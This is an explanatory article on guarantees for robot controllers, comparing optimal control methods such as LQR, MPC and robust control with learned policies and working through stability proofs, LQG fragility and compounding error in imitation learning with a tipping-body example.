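# Learned robot controllers and optimal control: guarantees, explainability and trust

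## What are the two kinds of controller, and what counts as a guarantee?

A robot controller is a rule that turns measurements of a robot into commands for its motors, many times a second. Engineers create these rules in two main ways. In optimal control, they write down a model of how the robot moves and a cost, and a computer works out the commands that minimise that cost. In robot learning, they fit the rule, usually a neural network, to data, which may be recordings of an expert at the task or the robot's own trial and error. Control theorists have long proved properties of controllers before anyone switches them on. Learned controllers now move four-legged robots over rough ground and handle objects using camera images, mostly without such proofs. How much the lack of proofs matters depends on what a proof would establish and what it would apply to.

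### The robot as a dynamical system

Both traditions describe a robot in the same way. The state x is the list of numbers that describes it at an instant, such as joint angles and velocities. The input u is what the controller commands. The disturbance w is whatever else moves the robot: wind, a shove, an uneven floor. Time runs in steps k, and the dynamics give the next state:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k))

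*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the whole field, uses this form throughout and counts errors in the model as part of w. A controller, or policy, is a function u = π(x). In practice it usually receives sensor readings instead of x, and these are noisy and often incomplete (a single photograph contains no velocities).

Feedback means using measurements to choose the input, and the robot and its controller running together form a closed loop. Each command changes the robot's next state, and so what the controller receives next. The guarantees discussed here therefore concern the loop rather than the controller alone, since a controller that is safe on one robot may be useless on a heavier one.

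A single example will serve for most of what follows, a body that tips over unless something corrects it:

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) + w(k)

Loosely, x is the lean in centimetres. The equation is close to one that people use for real robots. *Koopman DCM* (Caron, 2026) sets out the standard simplified model of a balancing legged robot, in which the centre of mass stays at a constant height h. One number then describes all the unstable motion. It is the position of the centre of mass plus its velocity divided by ω, where ω = √(g/h) and g is gravity. Without control, this number grows by a factor e^(ωδt) over each time step δt. For a centre of mass one metre up and a step of 58 milliseconds, the factor is 1.2. The robot corrects itself by shifting the point where the ground pushes on its feet. If that point can move 5 cm either way, u can be at most 1 cm per step.

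With no input, a lean of 1 cm grows to 6 cm after ten steps and 38 cm after twenty, which take a little over a second. The feedback rule u = −0.7x changes the loop to x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + w(k), which halves the lean at every step.

### Two routes to a controller

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) lists three ingredients of an optimal control problem: a model of the dynamics, a cost added up over time, and constraints such as torque limits. When the dynamics are linear, the cost is quadratic and there are no constraints, the solution is the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a fixed gain that multiplies the state. The −0.7 above is the LQR gain for the tipping body when the cost of each step is 0.56x² + u². Constraints and nonlinear dynamics usually call for model predictive control (MPC), in which the computer plans a finite stretch of future inputs, applies only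 the first, measures the new state, and plans again.

The simplest way to learn a policy is behaviour cloning, a form of imitation learning. Someone collects pairs of states and expert actions, where the expert can be a human operator or another controller. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the expert's, typically by minimising the average squared difference. Because this objective does not include the robot's dynamics, small copying errors can carry the robot into states that the demonstrations never covered.

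Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no expert, because the policy tries actions, usually in a simulator, and an algorithm adjusts it to collect more of a numerical reward. A reward is a cost with the sign reversed, and Schoellig and colleagues treat the RL and control formulations as equivalent. The two approaches differ in how much the designer has to know in advance. Vision-language-action models are large networks that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot actions. They learn mainly by imitation, often with RL added, and can have billions of parameters.

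Real machines combine the two approaches. An MPC can plan with a learned model, and a neural network can learn to imitate an MPC. Even a "purely learned" robot often relies on classical control. *Constructive Learning for Agile Underactuated Control* (Jimenez Rodriguez, 2026) points out that RL policies for walking robots typically output target joint positions, which a simple conventional feedback law then tracks.

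### Why learn a controller at all?

Model-based control works very well where a good model exists. Jimenez Rodriguez gives the example of the powered landing of orbital rockets. He argues for learning in tasks where the model is poor or takes too much computation to use. Simulations of cloth and other soft objects transfer badly to the real thing because these objects are sensitive to friction and material properties. Camera images are hard to use in an equation because nobody can easily write down the right action for every arrangement of pixels. When a robot makes and breaks contact with its surroundings, the planner has to choose between possible contacts at every moment, and there are soon too many combinations to search in the time available.

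Computing time can be a problem even with a good model. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) explains that a late command is based on a state the robot has already left. *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation...* (De Baecke, Acerbo and colleagues, 2026) reports computing times for a Furuta pendulum, a rod hinged to a motor-driven rotating arm. The MPC swings the rod up and balances it in minimum time, planning 60 steps of 30 milliseconds each. On a laptop, each solution took 114 milliseconds on average, nearly four times the planning step, and 733 milliseconds at worst. The worst case limits the reliable update rate to about 1.4 per second. A network trained to copy the MPC computes each command in under a millisecond on a graphics processor, fast enough for about 1,000 updates per second.

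The work moves to training, which in this case used about 1.2 million data points from the slow controller. The network is also harder to adjust, because it generally needs new data and retraining, whereas an engineer can give an MPC a new weight limit or cost function and run it again. However, *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) lists one advantage of networks: the effort of evaluating them can stay fixed as the state gains dimensions.

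### Properties one might want guaranteed

Stability is the most basic guarantee. An equilibrium, such as standing upright, is stable if trajectories that start near it stay near it, and asymptotically stable if they also converge to it. Stability is hard to prove because there are infinitely many trajectories, and for most robots nobody can write them in closed form.

The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way round this. Look for a function V of the state that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else and larger further out, and check that the loop always reduces it:

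V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) ≤ −α(‖x(k)‖)

Here ‖x‖ is the distance from the equilibrium, and α is zero at zero and grows with distance. Such a V is called a Lyapunov function. If the state stayed at least some fixed distance from the equilibrium forever, V would fall by at least a fixed amount at every step and eventually become negative, which is impossible. So the state gets arbitrarily close to the equilibrium, and because V never increases, it stays close afterwards.

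In *Underactuated Robotics*, Tedrake (2024) motivates the idea with the energy of a pendulum with friction. Friction drains energy whenever the pendulum moves, so we know it must end at rest without solving for its motion. (The energy briefly stops falling at the turning point of each swing, which takes a small extra argument to handle.) For the tipping body under u = −0.7x and no disturbance, V = x² works. Each step reduces V from x² to 0.25x², a loss of 0.75x², and this calculation holds for every possible starting x.

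A real robot never stops being disturbed, so exact convergence is too much to ask. Input-to-state stability asks that bounded disturbances cause only bounded deviations. In Lyapunov terms, V may now rise by an amount that depends on the size of w, but must still fall when the state is far away. If w in the example never exceeds W in size, then

|x(k)| ≤ 0.5^k · |x(0)| + 2W

The first term fades, so only the second remains in the long run, and disturbances of up to 1 mm then leave the body within about 2 mm of upright.

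Safety, meaning respecting constraints, is a separate matter. Suppose the robot must keep its lean under 10 cm. A lean of 6 cm satisfies the constraint, but the robot can no longer avoid breaking it later. Even with the full 1 cm correction at every step, the lean grows to 6.2 cm, then 6.44 cm, and passes 10 cm at the ninth step. The algebra two paragraphs back covered every x only because it left out the limit on u.

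Safety requires an invariant set, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside, that lies wholly within the constraints. With corrections of up to 1 cm and disturbances of up to 1 mm, the largest such set in this example is |x| ≤ 4.5 cm, since at the edge 1.2 × 4.5 − 1 + 0.1 = 4.5. A Lyapunov function V can also be used to find invariant sets. Tedrake shows that if V does not increase at any state where it is below a given level, those states form an invariant set.

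Constraint satisfaction also varies in strength. Brunke and colleagues distinguish constraints that always hold, constraints that hold with at least a stated probability, and constraints that the designer only encourages by adding a penalty to the cost function. Papers on all three kinds use the word "safe".

The last property is near-optimal cost, meaning that the controller does almost as well as the best possible one. An optimal controller can still be unstable, because it is optimal only for the cost function someone chose. Lee gives an example that fits the tipping body. An MPC looks one step ahead and penalizes the present lean and the present input, but not the resulting lean. The input that minimizes this cost is zero, so the robot falls over even though the controller finds the exact optimum at every step. A large enough penalty on the resulting lean fixes this. With weight r on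 the squared input and s on the squared next lean, the loop is stable exactly when s exceeds 0.2r.

### Four strengths of claim

Any of these properties can rest on very different evidence, and much confusion about learned controllers comes from running the kinds of evidence together.

The strongest guarantee is a proof that covers all states of a model, such as the calculation with V = x². It needs no trials, and it holds as long as the model accurately describes the system.

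The next kind of guarantee is a machine-checked proof for one network in one region. A network with thousands of weights is too large to analyse by hand, but software can bound its outputs over small patches of the state space and check a Lyapunov-type condition on each patch. Jimenez Rodriguez reports such a certificate for a neural controller on a simulated planar Segway, a balancing two-wheeler. If the state starts within a stated set around upright, the controller provably keeps it there, even if each physical parameter is wrong by up to 2 per cent. The certificate does not cover states outside that set, and retraining the network voids it.

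A statistical bound over a stated distribution might establish, with 95 per cent confidence, that the robot fails on fewer than one in a hundred starts drawn from a specified range. Jimenez Rodriguez argues that such a bound differs in kind from a Lyapunov certificate, because the certificate covers every trajectory from a region while the bound covers an average. The bound allows rare disasters and is of little use once the robot meets situations from another distribution.

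Observed success is the weakest claim and by far the most common. De Baecke and colleagues simulated their network and the MPC it copies from 1,000 random starts. Both succeeded from 91.5 per cent of them, the network alone from 4.2 per cent and the MPC alone from 4.3 per cent. The network was somewhat slower, with a median of 1.62 seconds to reach the target against 1.35, although from some starts it outperformed the MPC, whose solver does not always find the true optimum. This is good evidence that the network is about as capable as the MPC, but it does not prove that either will succeed from the next start. The same trials could support a statistical bound if reported with a stated confidence level, so the difference between the two kinds of claim depends partly on how carefully people report their results.

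This ranking is by logical strength, and a lower-ranked claim can be more useful. A thousand trials on the actual robot may deserve more trust than a theorem about an inaccurate model. Brunke and colleagues observe that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the problem's formulation. In practice, a claim is therefore meaningful only if it names a model, a region and a disturbance bound.

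All of these matter in a small example from Tedrake, where "the system is stable" would be a poor summary of any of the results. The system dx/dt = −x + x³, here in continuous time, returns to zero from any start between −1 and 1, and diverges from any start beyond those limits. If the coefficient of x³ is uncertain and may lie between 0.75 and 1.5, the region with a guarantee shrinks to |x| < 0.82. If the uncertainty is instead an unknown constant push of up to 0.25, convergence to zero is no longer guaranteed, but one can still prove that the state stays within about 0.82 of zero.

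### What each method offers

Schoellig and colleagues compile a table of the main learning-based methods with the guarantees that researchers have obtained for each. They present the entries as representative examples, not a full list. In condensed form:

| Method | What the designer supplies | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model fitted to data, then LQR or MPC | Linear structure or a choice of basis functions | Robust stability; constraints met robustly or with a stated probability |
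| Neural-network model of the dynamics, then MPC or Lyapunov design | Architecture, optionally some physics | Stability, using limits on how sharply the network's output can change |
| Predictive control directly from recorded trajectories | Sufficiently varied data, a long enough horizon | Stability, robustness, constraint satisfaction |
| Imitation learning and approximate MPC | An expert, human or MPC | Constraint satisfaction despite copying error, through safety margins or projection |
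| Model-based RL | A reward, optionally structure in the model | Safety through added Lyapunov or barrier functions, safety filters or soft constraints |
| Model-free RL | A reward and a definition of states and actions | None intrinsic |

Controllers generally come with fewer guarantees when the designer supplies less. "None intrinsic" means that nothing in the training procedure of model-free RL, which learns without any model of the dynamics, yields a guarantee. The resulting policies don't necessarily behave badly, but any assurance has to come from a later proof about the finished network, a safety filter that corrects dangerous commands, or trials.

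The imitation row calls for more caution than its wording suggests, because a guarantee for an imitating controller depends on a safety margin against copying error. An MPC can be designed with this margin, as in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, which constructs the approximation so that its error stays within a prescribed bound. A human demonstrator provides no such margin and no model from which to calculate one.

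## What does optimal control guarantee, and when do the guarantees lapse?

A network that copies an MPC can inherit a safety margin only if the MPC has one. Engineers can calculate how much error an optimal controller tolerates, and they can do it by hand for the tipping body.

### The regulator and its margins

Let each step cost x² + u², so that a centimetre of lean counts as much as a centimetre of correction. Suppose the lowest possible total cost from a lean x, added up over all future steps, is px² for some number p. The best input balances the cost of this step against the cost of everything after it:

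px² = min over u of [x² + u² + p(1.2x + u)²]

Setting the derivative to zero gives u = −Kx with K = 1.2p/(1 + p). Substituting this back leaves an equation in p alone, the Riccati equation:

p = 1 + 1.44p/(1 + p)

Its positive solution is p = 1.952, so K = 0.794 and the loop becomes x(k+1) = 0.406x(k) + w(k). The function V = 1.952x² is also a Lyapunov function because, without disturbances, it falls at every step by exactly that step's cost. With many states, p and K become matrices, but the argument is the same.

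If disturbances never exceed 0.1 cm, the state ends up within 0.1/(1 − 0.406) = 0.17 cm of upright. The loop also tolerates errors in the model. If the motors deliver m times the commanded input, the loop factor is 1.2 − 0.794m, which lies between −1 and 1 for any m from 0.25 to 2.77. The body therefore stays up with motors anywhere from a quarter to nearly three times their assumed strength, although the cost function has no term for this tolerance.

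In continuous time, such numbers follow from a general theorem. For dx/dt = ax + u with a positive and cost qx² + u², the optimal gain is a + √(a² + q), which is more than 2a. Stability needs only a gain above a, so half the optimal gain or anything larger is enough. The result extends to LQR with any number of states, where each input channel tolerates its gain being multiplied by any factor above one half, or an extra phase lag of up to 60 degrees.

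A lag of 60 degrees is a sixth of a cycle at the frequency where the loop's gain is one. The time delay this allows depends on how aggressive the controller is. If that frequency is 1,000 radians per second, the allowed delay is about one millisecond.

One condition of the theorem, as Bernhardsson and Åström state it in *Control System Design*, is that the cost has no term that multiplies state by input. Postlethwaite (2000), in *Re: question about robustness of LQR controllers*, adds that the controller must measure the full state, and that a sampled controller approaches these margins only as its sampling rate rises. The tipping body gets a new command every 58 milliseconds, so its upper limit is 2.77 instead of infinity.

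Engineers still rely on the result. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) compares an LQR with a controller designed by backstepping and finds that both have equally large margins at the flight condition it examines. The LQR's advantage is that its margins follow from an inequality, so they hold at every flight point a production design covers.

### What an estimator does to the margins

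Robots rarely measure their full state, so they usually estimate it with a Kalman filter, which runs a copy of the model alongside the robot and corrects the copy with each new measurement. For linear dynamics and Gaussian noise, applying the LQR gain to the filter's estimate gives the lowest possible expected cost. This combination is called linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. Unlike LQR, LQG control has no guaranteed margins, even though both its halves are optimal. Doyle (1978) showed this with a counterexample in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*.

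His system has two states and one noisy measurement y:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w
dx₂/dt = x₂ + m·u + w
y = x₁ + v

The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², the disturbance w has intensity σ, and the designer assumes m = 1. The optimal feedback is u = −f(x₁ + x₂) with f = 2 + √(4 + q). If the controller measures both states, the loop is stable for every m above 2/f, and since f exceeds 4, any m above one half will do. With the filter in the loop, whose own gain is d = 2 + √(4 + σ), stability also requires

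m < 1 + 1/(df)

Both d and f exceed 4, so this limit is always below 1.0625. It is 1.056 when q = σ = 1 and 1.0009 when q = σ = 1,000. In the second case, a motor 0.1 per cent stronger than assumed makes the system unstable. The filter's model still uses m = 1, so it mispredicts the effect of every command, and the feedback then acts on those wrong predictions.

Doyle pointed out that the stability margins shrink as designers penalise control effort less or assume more disturbance, although the folklore of the time recommended both adjustments to make a loop less sensitive. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) gives a discrete-time version of Doyle's example, sampled every tenth of a second, with a gain margin of only 0.9802 to 1.0007 and a phase margin of 0.07 degrees.

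The fragility comes from the LQG design rather than from Doyle's system. The simple rule u = −4(y + dy/dt), smoothed by a filter with a time constant of 0.01, uses the same single measurement and keeps the system stable for every m above about 0.51. Its LQG cost is higher because differentiating a noisy signal amplifies the noise. LQG achieves its lower cost here by relying on the model to be almost exactly right.

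An estimator does not always reduce the margins this much. In the wing-rock design, an observer that estimates disturbances leaves the margins at the inputs unchanged and puts an upper limit of 32 decibels, a factor of 40, on the gain of one sensor. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) proves that an LQG controller built on a slightly wrong model still stabilises the real system if the error is below a threshold, and that the extra cost then grows only with the square of the error. But the threshold depends on the system and must shrink towards zero in examples like Doyle's, so an LQG designer has to check the margins of each design separately.

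### Why MPC is stable

LQR does not account for limits on the control. The tipping body can correct by at most 1 cm per step, but the LQR correction, −0.794x, exceeds that in size once the lean x passes 1.26 cm. MPC plans within the limits, but only over a finite horizon, so the best plan over a few steps may lead to a state from which the robot cannot avoid falling.

The standard proof, which Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl (2017), in *Model Predictive Control*, give in full and Grüne (2013), in *Nominal Model Predictive Control*, gives in outline, deals with this by controlling where each plan ends. Every plan must finish in a terminal set, a region around the target where some simple controller respects all the limits and never leaves the region. The planner also adds a terminal cost F for the final state. Under the simple controller, F must fall at each step by at least that step's cost ℓ:

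F(x(k+1)) − F(x(k)) ≤ −ℓ(x(k), u(k))

For the tipping body LQR supplies everything: the terminal set is |x| ≤ 1.26 and the terminal cost is 1.952x².

Suppose the computer has found an optimal plan of N inputs with total cost V. The robot applies the first input and, if the model is exact, arrives where the plan predicted. The remaining N − 1 inputs are still valid from there, and the simple controller can add a final input that keeps the robot in the terminal set. Together these form a new plan of N inputs that satisfies every constraint. So the next planning problem has a solution, and by the same argument, so does every later one. Control theorists call this recursive feasibility.

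Compared with V, the cost of the shifted plan leaves out ℓ(x, u), the cost of the step just taken, adds the cost of one step at the end, and replaces the old terminal cost with a new one. By the inequality above, the last two changes add up to zero or less, so the shifted plan costs at most V − ℓ(x, u). The optimal plan from the new state costs no more than the shifted plan. V therefore falls at every step by at least the cost of that step, which makes it a Lyapunov function.

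The guarantee covers every state from which some plan can reach the terminal set in N steps. For the tipping body, a horizon of five steps covers leans of up to 3.5 cm, and ten steps covers leans of up to 4.4 cm. No horizon is long enough to extend the guarantee to 5 cm, where a full correction only just cancels the growth of the lean.

Many engineers leave out the terminal set and cost, and Grüne shows that the system can still be stable if the horizon is long enough. V must then fall at each step by at least a fraction α of that step's cost, and the robot's total cost is at most 1/α times the lowest achievable. As the horizon grows, α approaches 1. For the tipping body that fell under the one-step planner, planning one more step ahead is enough. With unit weights and no limit on u, the two-step plan gives u = −0.6x, which is stable.

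Grüne assumes throughout that the mismatch between model and robot is negligible and that the controller knows the full state. In practice an estimator has to supply the state, so the stability proof no longer covers the whole control loop, for the reason Doyle found.

### Planning with room for disturbances

The shifted-plan argument fails if the robot does not arrive where the plan predicted. Rawlings and colleagues warn that disturbances, model error and estimation error can destroy recursive feasibility. Baldivieso Monasterios and Trodden find that this can happen even when the planner has a prediction of a persistent disturbance. They recover the guarantees by modifying the terminal conditions and assuming that the disturbance changes only a limited amount between samples.

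Robust MPC plans for every disturbance up to a stated bound. Checking each possible sequence separately is expensive: Rawlings and colleagues estimate that it can take more than a million constraints in process control. For linear systems they describe a cheaper method, tube MPC. The computer plans a nominal trajectory x̄ with inputs ū as if there were no disturbance, and a fixed feedback law pulls the real robot towards it:

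u = ū − K(x − x̄)

In the example, the gap e = x − x̄ then follows e(k+1) = 0.406e(k) + w(k). As already shown, such a gap stays within 0.17 cm when disturbances are at most 0.1 cm, so all possible trajectories lie in a tube of that radius around the nominal one. Without the feedback, the tube's radius would grow to 2.6 cm after ten steps and 19 cm after twenty.

The planner now tightens the constraints by the size of the tube. To keep the real lean under 10 cm, the nominal lean must stay under 9.83 cm. The feedback may use up to 0.794 × 0.17 = 0.13 cm of correction, which leaves 0.87 cm for the plan. Since the nominal trajectory has no disturbance, the original stability proof applies to it unchanged. The real robot never breaks its constraints and ends up within 0.17 cm of upright.

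If the nominal trajectory can start anywhere within 0.17 cm of the real state and the horizon is long enough, the method works for starts arbitrarily close to 4.5 cm, the edge of the largest invariant set. The tightening therefore doesn't reduce the range of workable starts here, but it can reduce it greatly when disturbances are larger. At a bound of 0.75 cm, the feedback needs all the available correction, leaving none for the planner, although a differently designed controller could still hold leans of up to 1.25 cm. For nonlinear robots the tubes are harder to compute, and exact invariant sets are practical only in fairly low dimensions.

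### Where the proofs stop

The simplest way to lose the guarantee is for a disturbance to exceed the bound. For LQR without input limits this is fairly harmless, since doubling the disturbance only doubles the long-run deviation. With input limits, a large enough disturbance makes recovery impossible. A shove that gives an upright robot's centre of mass a speed of 16 cm per second takes x past 5 cm, and no shift of pressure under the feet can then prevent a fall. A person would take a step to recover, but the model doesn't include stepping.

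Errors about contact can be worse than errors about friction. If static friction in the drive cancels every correction smaller than 0.2 cm, the body keeps rocking by up to 0.3 cm. Input-to-state stability covers this case because the friction amounts to a disturbance of at most 0.2 cm. But if the robot stands with half of each foot over the edge of a step, the point of pressure can move only 2.5 cm, which limits each correction to 0.5 cm. A 3 cm lean, which the planner treats as recoverable, then grows to 3.1 cm despite the largest available correction, and the robot falls. The shortfall in correction is five times the disturbance bound in the tube design.

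The proofs also assume that each command arrives on time. If the LQR's commands reach the tipping body one step late, the loop oscillates but still settles, but if they arrive two steps late, a delay of 116 milliseconds, the loop is unstable. De Baecke and colleagues timed a pendulum MPC whose average solve takes about that long. If a solver runs out of time, the controller can fall back on the shifted plan. This is safe if the model is exact, and a robust design can keep it safe under bounded disturbances.

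MPC can remain stable even when the solver finds only a local minimum. The stability proof requires the new plan's cost to be no higher than the shifted plan's, but the new plan need not be optimal. A solver that starts from the shifted plan and accepts only improvements therefore keeps the guarantee, and Rawlings and colleagues develop a theory of suboptimal MPC for problems with many local minima. Performance still suffers, and the robot may take the long way round an obstacle because its first plan did.

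If a disturbance pushes the state to a point where no plan satisfies the constraints, the solver returns no command. Engineers usually avoid this by letting the planner violate constraints but penalizing it for doing so. Schoellig and colleagues explain why the penalty should include a term proportional to the violation. In convex problems, if that term is large enough, the planner violates constraints only when no plan satisfies them, and otherwise finds the original solution. The robot then always has a command, but it has no safety guarantee during a violation.

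Optimisation also tends to favour plans whose costs the model underestimates. If 100 plans each have a true cost of 10, and the model misjudges each cost by a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the plan with the lowest predicted cost will on average appear to cost about 7.5. Searching over more plans makes this underestimate larger. Bounding the model error and planning for the worst case protects against this, provided the bound holds throughout the region the optimiser searches, which may extend far from any data.

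Finally, the cost may leave out something people want. If the cost for carrying a cup of coffee counts time and motor effort but not spills, the controller can satisfy every theorem here and still spill the coffee. Margins and tubes don't help, because the controller is correctly minimizing the cost it was given.

### Robust control and the dispute over fragility

Control theorists responded to these problems by changing what they optimise. Doyle (1996), in *Robust and optimal control*, describes robust control as a reaction to perceived inadequacies of optimal control, and says the two have since effectively merged. Kwakernaak (1993), in *Robust Control and H∞-Optimization*, traces H-infinity control, the best-known form of robust control, to a 1979 conference paper by Zames.

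LQG minimises an average of the loop's squared response over all frequencies, whereas H-infinity control minimises the peak, the largest factor by which the loop can amplify a disturbance at any frequency. The peak matters because of the small-gain theorem. If the loop amplifies disturbances by at most γ, and the unmodelled part of the robot turns the state back into a disturbance with a gain below 1/γ, the combined system is stable, even if the unmodelled part is nonlinear or has its own dynamics.

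For the tipping body under LQR, γ is 1/(1 − 0.406) = 1.68, so the loop survives any unmodelled effect with a gain below 0.59. The rule u = −1.2x minimises the peak, bringing γ down to 1. It tolerates effects with a gain of up to 1 but makes larger corrections. It also fails when the motors are 1.83 times as strong as assumed, whereas LQR lasts until 2.77 times. Anyone who calls a controller robust therefore needs to state what it is robust against. Related methods, such as μ-analysis, handle several sources of error at once. Designers who want to keep LQG can use loop transfer recovery, which designs the filter as if there were extra noise at the motor input and can restore much of the LQR margin.

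Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997), in *Robust, fragile, or optimal?*, then argued that the new methods had a similar weakness. They gave examples of optimal and robust controllers, including H-infinity designs, that lose stability after extremely small changes to their coefficients. This matters because computers round numbers and engineers retune controllers on site.

The published replies questioned how general the problem was. *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Mäkilä, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998) contains an exchange that was partly about how the controller is implemented. Keel and Bhattacharyya rejected every objection. Moreira and Basilio, in *Fragility problem revisited*, showed that the original measure of fragility can be very conservative and proposed two others. But Mäkilä (2001), in *On stability, robustness and fragility*, confirmed that some standard ways of writing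 a controller can have vanishing margins for certain problems.

A controller's sensitivity to small coefficient errors depends on how it is written. For example, a discrete-time controller with ten internal modes, each decaying by a factor of 0.9 per step, is comfortably stable. Written as a single tenth-degree polynomial, it reaches the edge of instability when one coefficient changes by one part in ten billion. Written as a chain of ten simple stages, it is barely affected by an error of that size. Designers can also find controllers that are not fragile and come close to the optimal H-infinity cost. On balance, the critics seem right that optimal design does not make fragility inevitable, but Keel and Bhattacharyya were right that an optimum can be fragile and that designers should check.

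Some systems are fragile under any controller. For example, if commands to the tipping body take effect ten steps late (a little over half a second), no linear controller can guarantee stability against errors of more than about 13 per cent in the commands' effect. This limit applies when the error may vary with frequency. Without the delay, the limit is 83 per cent.

Learning from data does not remove these limits. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on the extra control cost of any method that turns recorded data into a linear controller for a partly observed linear system. The bound is high when the best controller is sensitive to parameters that are hard to estimate from the data, and classic fragile examples, including a variant of Doyle's, need a great deal of data. The bound still holds when the policy is given a longer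 history of measurements, a common remedy in RL. Lee and colleagues recommend running experiments that reveal the parameters the controller depends on most, and paying attention to the robot's design.

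## Why can a policy that copies its teacher accurately still fail?

Imitation learning rarely includes experiments designed to show what a controller depends on. An expert that controls a robot well keeps it close to where it should be, so recordings of the expert contain little information about what to do when the robot is elsewhere.

### A good fit with the wrong slope

Suppose the expert for the tipping body is the rule u = −0.7x, and random disturbances never exceed 0.01 cm. The lean then stays within 0.02 cm of upright. Someone records 150 pairs of lean and command, about nine seconds of balancing, and the equipment adds a random error of about 0.05 cm to each logged command. If we fit a straight line through the origin to these pairs, its slope has a standard error of about 0.6, so the fitted slope could easily be −0.1 instead of −0.7.

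On the recorded states, this copy's commands typically differ from the expert's by 0.004 cm, which is less than a tenth of the recording error and under half a per cent of the largest correction the robot can make. More recordings of similar length from the same expert would not reveal the difference. But with the copy in control, the loop becomes x(k+1) = 1.1x(k) + w(k), so deviations grow by a factor of 1.1 at every step and by a factor of about 117 over 50 steps. A lean of 0.01 cm passes 5 cm after 66 steps, in under four seconds, at which point even the expert could not prevent a fall.

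Roboticists call this compounding error, because each deviation makes the copy's next error larger, and that error adds to the deviation. The average size of the error is a poor predictor of failure. For example, a copy that is always off by 0.004 cm but has the right slope only makes the body lean an extra 0.008 cm.

More data would eventually solve the problem in this example, because each pair adds a little information about the slope. With 5,600 pairs, over five minutes of balancing, the standard error falls to 0.1.

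### Counting mistakes

An influential early analysis by Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed how a policy's rare mistakes can lead to a large total cost. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the policy picks a different action from the expert's with probability ε on the states the expert visits. After its first mistake, the robot may be in a state the demonstrations never covered, and in the worst case every remaining step costs 1. A mistake at step t can therefore add T − t to the cost, and summing over all steps gives an expected extra cost of up to about εT²/2. With one mistake in 10,000 steps and a task of 1,000 steps, that is about 50. If each mistake affected only its own step, the expected extra cost would be at most 0.1.

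A year later, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) to remove the quadratic growth. The engineer trains a policy, runs it on the robot, and asks the expert what it would have done in each state the robot reached. The engineer then adds these answers to the training data, retrains the policy, and repeats the cycle, so the policy learns from the states its own errors produce. If the expert can recover from any single mistake at little extra cost, the total extra cost grows only in proportion to T. In the example, the bad copy soon drifts to a lean of 1 cm, where the expert answers −0.7. This answer determines the slope to within about 0.05.

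DAgger needs an expert who remains available and can label states without being in control, which is awkward for a human operator. It also lets an unfinished policy drive the robot. Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues (2022) note in *TaSIL* that the amount of data required grows roughly linearly with the horizon if the training loss is strongly convex in the policy's parameters, and quadratically if it is only convex. Neither result covers neural networks, because their loss is not convex in their parameters.

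*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) points out a more basic difficulty with motor commands. A chess program can choose exactly the expert's move, but a network that outputs a torque almost never matches the expert's torque exactly. The paper shows that n exact samples are enough to learn a function of bounded slope to within about 1/n, yet the learned function can still differ from the true one at every new point. If each of these differences counts as a mistake, ε equals 1 and the bound is no longer useful.

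### Two robots that no demonstration can tell apart

Simchowitz and Pfrommer's own analysis with Jadbabaie starts from conditions that look easy. The expert is smooth and deterministic, the recordings are free of noise, and the robot is stable both under the expert's control and with no control at all. They use a strong form of stability that compares two copies of the robot with different starts and different inputs:

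‖x(t+1) − x′(t+1)‖ ≤ Cρ^t ‖x(1) − x′(1)‖ + Σ Cρ^(t−k) ‖u(k) − u′(k)‖

The sum runs over all steps k up to t. Because ρ is below 1, the effect of each past difference fades exponentially. The learning algorithm receives n recordings of H steps each. It cannot query the expert or move the robot, and it has no model of the dynamics.

Their main theorem concerns "simple" policies, whose average command is a smooth function of the current state and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. They construct a family of problems in which an algorithm can reach a small error ε_n on the expert's own states. Yet for any algorithm that returns simple policies, at least one problem in the family makes the expected extra cost in use at least

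c · min(1.05^H · ε_n, 1/(ML²))

where c is a constant and L and M limit the slope and curvature of the policy. Over 100 steps, 1.05^H is about 131. If ε_n shrinks in proportion to 1/n, offsetting another 100 steps takes 131 times as many demonstrations. The theorem restricts the policy and not the training method, so it also covers offline RL, which learns from recorded data and a reward without further trials.

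The core of the proof is a pair of linear systems. With one choice of the paper's parameter, they are:

System A: x₁ becomes 1.4x₁ + 0.6x₂ + u₁, and x₂ becomes −0.6x₁ + 0.2x₂ + u₂

System B: x₁ becomes −0.9x₁ + 0.6x₂ + u₁, and x₂ becomes 0.2x₂ + u₂

Both systems settle to zero without control input. In system A, this depends on the coupling between the two variables. x₁ would grow by itself, but it drives x₂ down, and x₂ then pulls x₁ back. Each system has its own expert, which brings x₁ to zero in a single step and cuts x₂ to a fifth of its value.

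The demonstrations that begin in this part of the state space all start with x₁ = 0, and both experts keep it there. On those states the experts use the same rule, u₁ = −0.6x₂ and u₂ = 0, and the two systems respond identically, so no number of these demonstrations is enough to tell which system produced them.

A policy that copies the rule cancels the influence of x₂ on x₁, which removes the coupling that kept system A stable. The policy can then affect the growth of x₁ only through a, the slope of u₁'s response to x₁. Each step multiplies x₁ by 1.4 + a in system A and by −0.9 + a in system B. System A is stable only if a lies between −2.4 and −0.4, and system B only if a lies between −0.1 and 1.9, so no value of a stabilises both. The best compromise, a = −0.25, makes deviations grow by 15 per cent a step in either system, or more than a thousandfold in 50 steps.

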